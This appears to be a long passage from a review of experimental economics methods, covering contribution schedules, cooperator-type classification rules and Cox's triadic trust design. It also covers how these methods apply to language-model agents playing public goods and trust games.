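The order of the tasks may explain part of the gap, since everyone in the first experiment chose a transfer before filling in the table. But the ratings separately support the idea that the table itself encourages matching. Its rows hold beliefs fixed, but a rising schedule may also partly reflect how the experimenter posed the question. The same concern applies to a language model, because its prompt contains the number it would need to match.

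### Schedules from a language model

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, elicited schedules from three open-weight Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Teo described a four-player game with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, then asked each model to suppose that the other three players would each contribute a certain amount. Teo asked twenty times for each of eleven amounts, from 0 to 20 in steps of 2.

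He then fitted a straight line to the answers. Its slope is the number of extra tokens the model gives when the others' average contribution rises by one token. An agent that matches the others exactly has a slope of 1, and one that ignores them has a slope of 0. Each row of the table shows results for one temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random as it rises. Standard errors are in brackets.

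| Temperature | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 (0.07) | 0.31 (0.17) | 0.55 (0.15) |
| 0.5 | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.34 (0.18) | 0.70 (0.07) |
| 0.7 | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.27 (0.17) | 0.57 (0.09) |
| 1.0 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.16) | 0.49 (0.08) |
| 1.3 | 0.14 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.17) | 0.47 (0.08) |

The slope rises with model size at every temperature, but only the largest model's response is both strong and precisely measured. The middle model's slopes are all less than two standard errors from zero. With twenty answers at each point, standard errors that large suggest its schedule was far from a straight line. Teo places the largest model in a human range of 0.5 to 0.7, which he credits to Fischbacher and colleagues' 2001 experiment, but they did not report a slope.

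Teo also had the models play the game for ten rounds. He used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varied the temperature, the wording, the numerical precision and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. He ran 24 groups of four in each of the 360 combinations. For comparison he used 96 people in St. Gallen, whose contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. On average, the models' contributions rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round.

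The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it lasted ten rounds. A player thinking ahead might do the same. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature, whereas people usually give less. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and stick to it, without revising their expectations during play.

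Other model families show a similar mismatch. Bin Tareaf had eleven models play a ten-round game with the same endowment and return. Eight of them began close to the human level, but none ended close to it.

### From the schedule to the tenth round

A schedule can also predict repeated play, and in people it explains well why contributions fall. In the 2001 experiment, only 11.9% of the entries in conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average. Most of these participants wanted to give a little less than the group. If each member gives 80% of the previous round's average, an average contribution of 10 tokens in the first round falls to 8 in the second and 1.3 in the tenth. Free riders make contributions fall faster. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) likewise traces the decline to people's wish to contribute less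 than others.

At first sight, Teo's largest model breaks this link. Its schedule slopes like a conditional cooperator's, yet its contributions don't fall. But a slope alone doesn't predict a fall. Suppose all four players have the same straight-line schedule and expect the others to repeat their last average. Then

next contribution = intercept + slope × last average

where the intercept is what a player gives when the others give nothing. If the slope is below 1, contributions move towards intercept / (1 − slope). With a slope of 0.57, the largest model's value at a temperature of 0.7, three different intercepts give three different paths:

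| Intercept | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 3.4 | 10 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 14.0 |

Teo doesn't report intercepts, the amounts a model would give when others give nothing. With neutral wording, the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave 8.0 tokens in the last round, about what a schedule with an intercept of 3.4 would produce. The slopes and trends therefore don't show whether the model gives steadily because it ignores what happens in the game, as Teo believes, or because it faithfully follows a schedule that is generous even when others give nothing.

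The two sets of results also come from different conditions. The trends average over several wordings and include models without instruction training, while the schedule prompt used neutral wording only. That prompt also described ten rounds with the same four participants, so a model could have contributed in order to encourage the others.

A better test would collect one agent's full schedule under one prompt. In each round of play, the experimenter would then ask the agent what it expects the others to give, and compare the schedule's entry for that amount with what the agent contributes. Teo's materials already include a prompt that asks for this expectation. The match would not be perfect even in people, because *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games* (2019) found that repeated play changes people's preferences to some extent as well as their beliefs.

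### Putting the table into a prompt

Giving the table to a language model involves several decisions that never arise with people. The biggest is whether to ask for all the rows at once. A participant in Zurich could see the whole table, so a single prompt with 21 rows is the closest copy of the original procedure. But a language model writes its answers in order, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next. After 0, 1, 2 and 3, it may write 4 simply because that continues the sequence, so a smooth rising schedule from a single prompt is weak evidence of 21 considered decisions.

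Teo avoided this by asking about each amount in a fresh context. The answers are then independent, but the model can't adjust them to fit together, and the schedule may rise and fall irregularly. A third option is to ask about the amounts one at a time in a continuing conversation, but then earlier answers again influence later ones.

Wang and colleagues used a different task, giving models 25 decisions about dividing a budget either in a single prompt or over a continuing conversation. The choices of the small Llama and Qwen models were less consistent with any single goal when all 25 decisions were in one prompt, but those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek were not. In their separate tests, offering a list of options instead of asking models to give their own number changed the answers in about half of the games.

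If several rows share a prompt, their order also matters. A model may fill in an ascending table by counting up, so an experimenter should at least try descending and shuffled versions. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Asking about each row in a fresh context removes the effect of row order, but not the effect of the order of any options within each question.

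Temperature affects the slope as well as the spread. Contributions can't go below 0 or above 20, so random errors push answers up at the bottom of the table and down at the top, which flattens the line. This may be why Teo's slopes for the largest model were lowest at the two highest temperatures. At a temperature of zero, by contrast, twenty repetitions would mostly return the same answer. Using each model's default temperature doesn't make models comparable, because the defaults differ. In Wang and colleagues' study they ranged from 0.3 for DeepSeek to 1 for GPT-4o.

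Some models can also reason at length before they answer, and an experimenter may be able to switch this off, as Bin Tareaf did for the Qwen3 models. This could matter a great deal. In the repeated public goods games of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where agents could join a group with sanctions, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B mostly contributed more as the game went on. The reasoning model o1-mini eventually contributed nothing, and o1-preview's contributions fluctuated. But these models differ in much besides reasoning, so to isolate its effect on a schedule, an experimenter would have to collect the table twice from the same model, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

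Finally, a program can run the draw among four agents and credit the points, but the die gives them little incentive when the money is hypothetical. Evidence from people suggests this may not matter much. After the 2001 experiment, participants filled in the table again as a questionnaire with no money at stake, and the results were almost identical. But they had just completed a paid version and may have wanted to be consistent.

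It is still worth describing the draw in the prompt, to make clear that the others' contributions are already fixed when the model's table counts. Teo's prompt did not include this explanation. Of the twelve earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described hypothetical payments in the prompt, two did so for only some tasks, and six did not.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a contribution schedule from a frontier model released in 2026. The models Teo tested are from an older generation and small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes public goods games with three rates of return, but its evidence comes from repeated play.

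The nearest substitute is *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), which asked models for a choice at every decision point of a game in which two players take turns choosing Take or Pass. GPT-5.1 was the most cooperative, always passing in one version of the game and seldom taking before the second half in the other. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third decision point on.

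These answers form a rough contribution schedule that uses position in the game as a proxy for the others' generosity. In games of this type, Take normally ends play, so at a later decision point the partner has cooperated for longer and fewer moves remain. Taking late may therefore reflect weak reciprocity or anticipation of the game's end. Some of the smaller models may also have misunderstood the game. GPT-5.4-Nano chose Take at most decision points, and it failed the study's comprehension test almost every time, usually at the fourth question.

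## Sorting contribution schedules into cooperator types

With 21 entries and 21 possible amounts for each, two people rarely write the same schedule. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, report that 551 people in earlier experiments produced 397 different schedules, 381 of which belonged to only one person. Researchers therefore sort schedules into a few types:

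- A free rider gives nothing, whatever the others give.
- A conditional cooperator gives more when the others give more.
- An unconditional cooperator gives the same positive amount, whatever the others give.
- A hump-shaped contributor, or triangle cooperator, gives more as the others give more, but only up to a point, and then gives less.
- Everyone else is unclassified.

These labels describe the shape of a schedule and not the motive behind it.

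### The 2001 rule and its revision

The original rule comes from Fischbacher and colleagues' 2001 experiment in Zurich, which counted participants as free riders only if they entered 0 in all 21 rows. Participants were conditional cooperators if their schedule rose without ever falling, or if its Spearman correlation with the others' average contribution was positive and significant at the 1% level. The Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one list of numbers rises with another. The team identified hump-shaped schedules by eye.

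Of the 44 participants, 22 (50%) were conditional cooperators, 13 (30%) were free riders and 6 (14%) had hump-shaped schedules. One of the remaining three gave one token in every row, but the rule had no category for unconditional cooperators.

Other laboratories repeated the experiment but did not always sort people in the same way. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, gathered 17 of these replications, with more than 7,000 people, and wrote a more exact rule. Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?*, restate it as follows:

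- Free rider: every entry is 0.
- Unconditional cooperator: every entry is the same positive number.
- Conditional cooperator: the Pearson correlation between the entries and the others' contributions is at least 0.5, or the schedule never falls and ends higher than it starts. (The Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists follow a straight line.)
- Triangle cooperator: for some turning point, the correlation is at least 0.5 up to that point and −0.5 or lower from there on. A schedule also qualifies if it never falls before its peak, never rises after it, and is lower at both ends.
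- A schedule that fits both of the last two definitions belongs to a conditional cooperator if its last entry is above its own average, and otherwise to a triangle cooperator.

In the pooled data, 61% of people were conditional cooperators, 19% free riders, 10% triangle cooperators and 4% unconditional cooperators, which leaves about 6% unclassified.

Four invented schedules illustrate the two rules. Each lists how many tokens a player gives when the others give an average of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20.

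| Player | Schedule | 2001 rule | Thöni and Volk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-matcher | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator |
| Flat giver | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Other | Unconditional cooperator |
| Erratic giver | 4, 0, 6, 2, 8, 4, 10, 2, 8, 6, 10 | Other | Conditional cooperator |
| Hump-shaped giver | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5 | Hump-shaped | Triangle cooperator |

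The flat giver changes type only because Thöni and Volk added a category, while the erratic giver does so because the two rules set different thresholds. The erratic giver's Pearson correlation of 0.56 is high enough for Thöni and Volk's rule. Its Spearman correlation of 0.55 is too low for the 2001 rule, which requires significance at the 1% level. With 11 rows, that takes a correlation of about 0.75, compared with about 0.56 for the original 21. The 2001 rule is therefore stricter for shorter tables, which matters for language-model studies like Teo's that ask about fewer amounts.

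The hump-shaped giver's schedule has an overall correlation of 0.54, so it also meets the criterion for a conditional cooperator. The tie-breaker classifies it as hump-shaped because its last entry (5) is below its average (6.5).

### Whether a cooperator has to match the others

The half-matcher gives less than the others in every row but the first, yet both rules classify it as a conditional cooperator. In *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, Schäffer, Král and Kun (2025) argue that someone who consistently gives less than the others is a free rider, and they reserve "conditional cooperator" for people who always give at least as much as the others do.

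Their survey of 265 people in Hungary, mostly university students, shows how much the classification depends on the rule used. Under the 2001 rule, 80.4% were conditional cooperators. Under the new rule, 42.6% matched the others exactly and 16.6% never gave less than the others. Another 13.6% were "conditional free riders", who never gave more than the others, and 6.4% gave more in some rows and less in others. The survey paid participants nothing, so the high level of cooperation may not carry over to games with money at stake.

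The new rule also broadens the definition of an unconditional free rider to include anyone who always gives less than 25% of the endowment. The flat giver, who always gives 4 tokens out of 20, is therefore an unconditional free rider under this rule but an unconditional cooperator under Thöni and Volk's. Other studies have set the cutoff at an average of 10% or 20%, or have allowed a single token. Comparing the share of free riders in two studies therefore requires checking the cutoff each one used.

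### Letting the types come from the data

Cluster analysis groups similar schedules first and then defines types by what each group has in common. Clustering the 551 earlier schedules produced five typical patterns: giving nothing, giving half the others' average, matching that average, giving everything, and giving half the endowment. The matchers, whom Fallucchi and colleagues call strong conditional cooperators, made up 38.8% of participants. Those who gave about half the others' average are weak conditional cooperators.

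To classify a new schedule, Fallucchi and colleagues measure its distance from each pattern:

distance = sum over all rows of |player's entry − pattern's entry|

The rule gives each schedule the type of the nearest pattern, which makes all four invented players weak conditional cooperators. The half-matcher fits that pattern exactly. The flat giver is 31 tokens away from it and 44 from the free rider, so it gets the same label although it never responds to what others give. The rule also classifies every player, however erratic their answers, because every schedule has a nearest pattern. Publishing the distance along with the type would show which schedules fit their type poorly.

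Fallucchi and colleagues also tested whether strong conditional cooperators merely copy the contributions they are shown. They added three games in which a player earns the most by contributing something. In one of these, the selfish choice is 7 tokens whatever the others do, and giving less than 7 leaves everyone worse off. Someone who copies would still give 3 when the others give 3. Most of the strong conditional cooperators instead matched the others when matching raised the group's earnings and gave the selfish amount when matching would have hurt everyone. This is good evidence against imitation in people, and the same games would be a useful test for imitation in a language model.

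### Types from two answers

The sequential prisoner's dilemma gives a shorter classification. A second mover who copies the first mover's choice is a conditional cooperator. One who always defects is selfish, one who always cooperates is an altruist, and one who does the opposite of the first mover is a mismatcher.

Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, had 232 Americans play the prisoner's dilemma and fill in a contribution table for the public goods game, then sorted the tables by Thöni and Volk's rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, 58% of participants were conditional cooperators and 34% were selfish. In the public goods game, 79% were conditional cooperators and 14% were free riders.

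Of the conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, 93.3% were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game, but so were 79% of all participants. Only 34.6% of the selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma were free riders in the public goods game, and more than half were conditional cooperators. If altruists are counted as unconditional cooperators, 66% of participants had the same type in both games, compared with about 51% expected if the two classifications were unrelated.

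Part of the mismatch probably comes from the choices each game allows. Someone who wants to contribute half as much as others can do so in the public goods table but has to choose all or nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. The results fit this explanation, since about half of the weak conditional cooperators cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection, compared with almost 80% of the strong ones. Eichenseer and Moser also suggest that some people misunderstand the public goods game, which is more complicated, and look cooperative by mistake.

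### People who fit no standard type

Almost all the evidence for the standard types comes from laboratory or online experiments in rich countries. Allen and colleagues used the method in rural Mozambique, interviewing 1,248 people in 156 communities. Each person received 100 meticais (about 1.55 dollars). Anywhere from none to seven of the other households surveyed in their community might donate to a new school meals programme, and they said how much they would donate in each case. A coin flip decided whether this schedule or an unconditional donation would count.

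Thöni and Volk's rule left 57% of these people unclassified. Only 16% were conditional cooperators, and fewer than 1% were free riders. Allen and colleagues then added two types by reversing two of the definitions. "Counter conditional cooperators", who give less as more others give, made up 30% of the sample, and "V-shaped cooperators", who give less up to a point and then more, made up 19%. Adding these types reduced the unclassified share to 12%. When people were asked about volunteering time, 35% were counter conditional cooperators.

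People who give less when others give more are not necessarily selfish. A school needs only so much soap, so a household might reasonably give most when nobody else does. Allen and colleagues also suspect that the payoff from the public good was part of the reason, since a school meals programme doesn't return a fixed amount per token as the laboratory game does. Their interviewers asked about the number of donors instead of the average amount, and read out the questions one at a time. The team doubts that such changes could explain so large a difference.

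Rural poverty alone doesn't seem to explain it either. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) inferred types from repeated play in Honduran villages and found a different mix, with 48.4% conditional cooperators and 8.5% free riders. The shape of the payoffs may also explain some hump-shaped schedules. In a hunt that succeeds once enough people join, extra help is wasted. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) argues that a hump-shaped strategy can do well in such situations by avoiding excess contributions.

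### Whether a type is a stable trait

When the payoffs stay the same, types are moderately stable. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which half the participants kept the same type across three tests over five months. In another, 66% kept theirs over four months in one version of the game and 59% in the other. In two others, conditional cooperation declined with repetition.

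Baader and colleagues had 106 online workers and 143 students play eight versions of the sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs and no feedback between games. More than 70% of each group changed their second-mover strategy at least once. Only 13% of the workers and 10% of the students were conditional cooperators in all eight games, while 13% of the workers and 19% of the students always defected.

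The changes depended on the payoffs. People cooperated conditionally more often when they gained less by defecting and when defecting cost the first mover more. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts this, because a second mover returns cooperation only if their guilt (β) exceeds a threshold, which rises with the gain from defecting and falls with the first mover's loss.

In one version of the game, defecting after cooperation gained the second mover 100 points and cost the partner 410, so the threshold for β was 0.20. In another, it gained 300 and cost the partner 320, so the threshold was 0.48. A person with a β of 0.3 would be a conditional cooperator in the first game and a free rider in the second, without any change in preferences.

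Selfish players who sometimes make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, since they would make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. To check this, Baader and colleagues had 97 second movers respond to cooperation in 64 games, and separately estimated the noise in each person's choices and their concern for the partner. About two-thirds put a significantly positive weight on the partner's payoff. In the 2024 published version, Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" but results from the game's incentives acting on underlying preferences.

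Paying people seems to matter less than changing the payoffs. In *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, Fallucchi, Leina and Quercia (2026) gave 259 students a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma and, at least a week later, a paid one with different amounts. Over 70% were the same type in both games. Survey questions about reciprocity predicted the paid choices weakly or not at all. If the same is true of language models, having one play a hypothetical game will reveal more than asking it whether it returns favours.

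### What a type means for a language model

Like a person's type, a language model's type can depend on the payoffs, and it can also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o would count as a conditional cooperator under one of the two prompts used by Lu and colleagues and as an altruist under the other. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that the size of the payoffs affects models' choices. A type therefore describes how a model behaves with a particular prompt and set of payoffs.

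*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) applied a classifier based on the 2001 rule to language-model agents that draw on a shared resource. In one condition, 95% of the agents built on the Nova models took less when others took more. In another condition, 51% did, 27% took more when others took more, and 22% could not be classified.

In a game about taking, a conditional cooperator takes less when others take less. This study instead treats taking less when others take more as the equivalent of conditional cooperation in the 2001 experiment. By the first definition, the 95% resemble the counter-conditional cooperators of Mozambique, and the 27% are the conditional cooperators. The classifier also labels an agent that never takes anything "unclassifiable", although such an agent is as generous as the game allows, so some of the 22% may be unconditional cooperators.

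Random variation in a model's answers can also produce unclassified schedules. Suppose a model's average schedule is a straight line with slope b, and its individual answers vary around that line with standard deviation s. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 20 tokens, the typical correlation in a single sampled schedule is roughly

√(b²V / (b²V + s²))

where V is the variance of the others' contributions across the rows, which is 40 for the 11 amounts from 0 to 20. For a half-matcher, b is 0.5. If s is 4 tokens, the typical correlation is 0.62, which satisfies Thöni and Volk's rule but not the 2001 rule with 11 rows. If s is 6, it is 0.47, and a typical sample fails both. Averaging 20 answers in each row before classifying raises the correlation to 0.92 even in the noisier case.

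Free riders are even easier to misclassify, because both rules require a zero in every row. A model that gives nothing 98% of the time, independently in each row, will produce 21 zeros in only 65% of samples. Under Thöni and Volk's rule, contributing one token in the last row turns a free-rider schedule into a conditional cooperator's. If the token is in the first row instead, the schedule is unclassified, and if it is in any other row, the schedule is classified as a triangle cooperator's.

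Averaging schedules across samples can also produce a schedule that appears in none of them. If a model matches the others' contributions exactly in half of its samples and gives nothing in the rest, its average schedule matches half of what they give. Researchers should therefore report both the average schedule and the share of samples that fall into each type, along with the rule they used to assign types.

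Those shares are meaningful only if the model fills in a whole table each time. When each row comes from a separate conversation, as in Teo's study, a researcher who combines the answers into schedules is classifying schedules that the model never gave. In that case, the average schedule and the spread of answers in each row are the right things to report.

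## Dictator baselines and triadic designs: separating reciprocity from altruism

Several motives can explain why a responder returns money in a trust game, just as several can explain a rising contribution schedule. Suppose both players start with 10 dollars, the sender passes on 5, and the experimenter triples it. The sender now has 5 dollars and the responder 25. A responder who dislikes inequality returns 10, so that both end with 15. An altruist who thinks a dollar does more good in the poorer player's hands also returns something, and so does a reciprocal responder, who wants to repay the sender for taking a risk. Only the reciprocal responder is reacting to what the sender did. The other two would give the same amount if the experimenter had started the sender with 5 dollars and the responder with 25.

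### Three treatments and two subtractions

The economist James Cox turned this thought into an experiment, the triadic design. Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, compared three treatments, each with different participants:

- Treatment A is the trust game in its original form, with 10 dollars for each player and a multiplier of 3. The responder can return any part of the tripled amount.
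- Treatment B takes away the responder's decision. The sender can still pass on up to 10 dollars, and the experimenter still triples it, but nothing can come back.
- Treatment C takes away the sender's decision. Each pair starts with the amounts that a pair in treatment A had after the sender's move, such as 5 and 25 dollars. The responder can then give the other player as much as in treatment A.

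Treatments B and C are both dictator games, because only one player decides anything. They serve as baselines for two subtractions:

trust = amount sent in A − amount sent in B

positive reciprocity = amount returned in A − amount returned in C

Treatment C isolates reciprocity. A responder there has the same money and options as in treatment A, but owes the other player nothing. Cox assumes that each responder has a favourite amount to give, and likes the result less the further it moves from that amount. Suppose a responder would give 5 dollars in treatment C but returns 8 in treatment A. Judged by the payoffs alone, returning 8 dollars is worse for this person than returning 5, which they could also have done. The only difference between the treatments is the sender's trusting act, so the responder accepted the worse result because of what the sender did. Since treatments A and C use different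 people, the experiment can establish this only for averages.

Cox took several precautions to protect the comparison. Participants made their choices under code letters and collected their pay from sealed envelopes, so nobody could reward or blame them afterwards. Responders in treatment C saw a table showing that the more they had received, the less the other player had. Cox did not tell them that the amounts came from earlier participants' decisions, because knowing this might have made them feel grateful to someone.

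### Trust replicates better than reciprocity

Cox published the best-known results in 2004, and *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reports the averages. The table shows these averages alongside the different data from Cox's 2000 draft and data from a later online experiment. All amounts are in dollars.

| | Sent in A | Sent in B | Returned in A | Returned in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
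| Cox's 2000 draft | 6.00 | 5.81 | 7.17 | 5.10 |
| Cox's 2004 article | 5.97 | 3.63 | 4.94 | 2.06 |
| Online experiment (1-dollar endowment) | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

In the 2004 data, trust is estimated at $2.34 and positive reciprocity at $2.88, and both differences are statistically significant. The baselines are also large. According to EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, 19 of 30 senders gave money in treatment B and 13 of 32 responders did in treatment C. About 42% of the average return in the trust game would have come back without any trusting act.

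In the 2000 draft, Cox divided the money differently. The difference in amounts sent was only 0.19 dollars, which could easily be chance (p = 0.389), so he found no evidence of trust. The difference in returns was significant in a test comparing averages (p = 0.017) but not in one comparing whole distributions. Cox attributed about two-thirds of the returned money to concern for the other player's payoff and one-third to reciprocity.

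*Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) reports the online experiment. Mayo and colleagues recruited as many pairs as Cox had in 2004, but from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They clearly reproduced Cox's evidence of trust (p = 0.001) but not of reciprocity (p = 0.239). Roughly half of those who started the experiment dropped out, but the researchers found no sign that dropout or participants' understanding of the instructions explained the missing reciprocity. They did find weak evidence of reciprocity (p = 0.070) after controlling for how long responders had waited and how fast they decided.

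The online experiment was small, and its standard deviations imply a 95% interval for reciprocity of roughly −0.20 to 0.38 dollars. That interval includes 0.29 dollars, which is Cox's 2004 effect scaled to a 1-dollar endowment. Reciprocity disappeared online mainly because responders gave so much in treatment C, where they had no favor to return. They returned 102% of the amount sent in treatment A and 88% of the corresponding amount in treatment C, compared with about 83% and 35% in Cox's 2004 experiment.

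Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) found the same split in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, when they ran Cox's design online with participants in the United States. Senders again passed on more when the responder could return money, but responders did not return significantly more to senders who had chosen to trust them. At least in this design, the evidence that people trust is therefore firmer than the evidence that they show positive reciprocity.

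A minus B also has complications as a measure of trust, because the amount sent in treatment A reflects both an expected return and a fear of betrayal. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan in which the difference was larger for people who expected to get more back, as it should be if it measures trust. But they also describe work by Bohnet and Zeckhauser showing that people demand better odds before relying on another person than before taking an equivalent gamble, apparently because people mind being betrayed more than being unlucky.

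### Keeping the outcome and removing the choice

Treatment C removes the sender's move. Other experiments keep the move but don't let the partner choose it. Outcome-based theories predict that removing this choice makes no difference, while theories in which only intentions matter predict that reciprocity disappears.

In Sally Blount's 1995 ultimatum experiment, offers came from the proposer, an outside party or a random draw. As Cox summarises the results, responders rejected fewer offers when they were random, which counts against outcome-only theories. But they rejected offers from the outside party about as often as offers from the proposer. That is hard for theories of intention to explain too, since the rejection cost the proposer money for an offer somebody else had made. Some responders may object to any person treating them unfairly, and care less about who loses money when they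 reject an offer.

McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, applied the idea to kindness. In their involuntary trust game, the rules forced the sender to trust the responder. *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* reports a related experiment, a two-choice game with a dictator control. When the sender had chosen to trust, 21 of 33 responders (64%) cooperated. In the control, where the sender made no such choice, 8 of 24 (33%) did. The paper describes McCabe and colleagues' results as showing essentially the same pattern. An outcome-based theory such as Fehr and Schmidt's cannot explain the gap, but reciprocity cannot explain all of the cooperation either, since a third of responders cooperated without any trusting act.

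The broadest test uses the moonlighting game, in which the sender can either give money or take it, and the responder can either reward or punish. Using this game, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, found that responders cared whether the sender intended the outcome, both when rewarding and when punishing. Theories based only on outcomes or only on intentions did not fit the data. Theories that combine the two, such as Falk and Fischbacher's model with its intention factor, were consistent with the results.

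Some experiments have not found positive reciprocity. Cox's review includes a study by Gary Charness in which employees chose how much effort to give in return for a wage. They gave somewhat more when an outside party or a random draw set the wage than when the employer did, the opposite of what positive reciprocity predicts. In another study in the review, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels had one player choose between two identical options and found no significant change in how the other player responded. Together with the failed online replications, these results suggest that positive reciprocity in one-shot games is real in some settings but fragile, which makes it a poor assumption about an AI agent.

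### Language models in the trust game

The early work on language models used half of Cox's design. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had GPT-4 and several older or smaller models play the sender in treatments A and B. They gave each model 53 invented personas, with names, jobs and backgrounds, and compared the results with Cox's:

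| | Sent in A | Sent in B | Difference | Share of A also sent in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 91% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity much as people do, while models with fewer parameters, such as Llama2-13b, do not. But GPT-4 sent only slightly more in the trust game than it would have sent to a partner who could return nothing. The difference was in the same direction as the human one but a quarter of the size, and only borderline significant (p = 0.05, one-sided). The comparison also concerns what a sender expects of others, and an agent could expect reciprocity from everyone without ever showing any. None of the study's six games kept the responder's decision while removing the sender's.

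In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) studied responders by typing trust games into the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players had 12 points, and the game lasted either one round or up to six. All three chatbots returned points in the one-round game. ChatGPT-4 and Claude, but not Bard, exchanged more in the repeated game, as one would expect from players who see a benefit in future rounds.

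Even in the one-round game, where future rounds play no part, the returns mix reciprocity with altruism and dislike of inequality. Ou and colleagues used a dictator game only to sort their human comparison group into selfish and unselfish players, so the chatbots had no dictator baseline. Each request also asked a chatbot to play both sides of the game, 30 times for the one-round version. A responder's "reply" to a sender's trust was therefore one number in a long text written by a single model. Telling the chatbot to be selfish or unselfish affected the results more than the choice of chatbot or game.

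Scale doesn't solve the problem. Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, built a simulator for very large populations and gave its agents profiles from a worldwide survey of values. In their trust games, responders running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash returned more when senders sent more, in roughly a straight line, and most transfers earned the sender a profit. Guan and colleagues read this as a norm of reciprocity. But an inequality-averse responder produces a straight line as well. If both players start with 10 dollars and the sender passes on s, equal payoffs require

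10 − s + r = 10 + 3s − r, so r = 2s

where r is the amount returned. This responder returns 2 dollars for every dollar sent, and would do the same if nobody had sent anything and the money had arrived by accident. More agents make the line more precise without making its cause any clearer.

### Altruism inside a model

Another approach is to look for altruism in a model's internal activity. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* studied the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers first told the model to act as either a generous or a selfish person in the dictator game. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into simpler components called features, to find the features that differed most between the two roles. They used these features to build a steering vector, a fixed pattern they could add to the model's activity to push it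 toward generosity or subtract to push it toward selfishness.

Without steering or a persona, the model gave away 46.4% of its money as dictator, compared with about 28% for people. As sender in the trust game, it passed on only 16.4%. Steering toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. Features found in the dictator game, which doesn't involve trust, can therefore produce a large change in apparent trust.

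Without steering, the model gives 46.4% to someone who can return nothing but only 16.4% to someone who can, so its "trust", measured as A minus B, would be negative. The comparison is not exact, because the 46.4% comes from a dictator game in which the experimenter doesn't multiply the gift, unlike in treatment B. Even so, it suggests that the model treats sending money in the trust game as an investment to be cautious about, and sharing it in the dictator game as a matter of fairness.

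The vector probably encodes more than altruism. Steering the model toward generosity also raised the lowest ultimatum offer it would accept, whereas an altruist should accept lower offers, because rejecting them leaves the proposer with nothing. A vector that encodes a preference for equal shares would explain both effects better. The experiment tested only senders in the trust game, but steering could also help study responders. If steering toward selfishness eliminated returns in treatment C but left some in treatment A, reciprocity would seem to depend on something other than the features the vector encodes.

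### Treatment C for an AI agent

Running treatment C on an agent takes one extra prompt. Suppose a researcher tests an agent as a responder 100 times in treatment A. Each prompt explains that both players had 10 dollars, that the other player chose to pass on 5, and that the agent now has 25 and can return up to 15. In another 100 fresh conversations, the agent learns only that it has 25 dollars, that the other player has 5, and that it can give up to 15. The researcher also tests the agent as a sender in treatments A and B. Invented results might look like this:

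| Decision | Treatment A | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent | 6.0 | 5.0 (treatment B) | Trust: 1.0 |
| Amount returned | 8.0 | 6.5 (treatment C) | Positive reciprocity: 1.5 |

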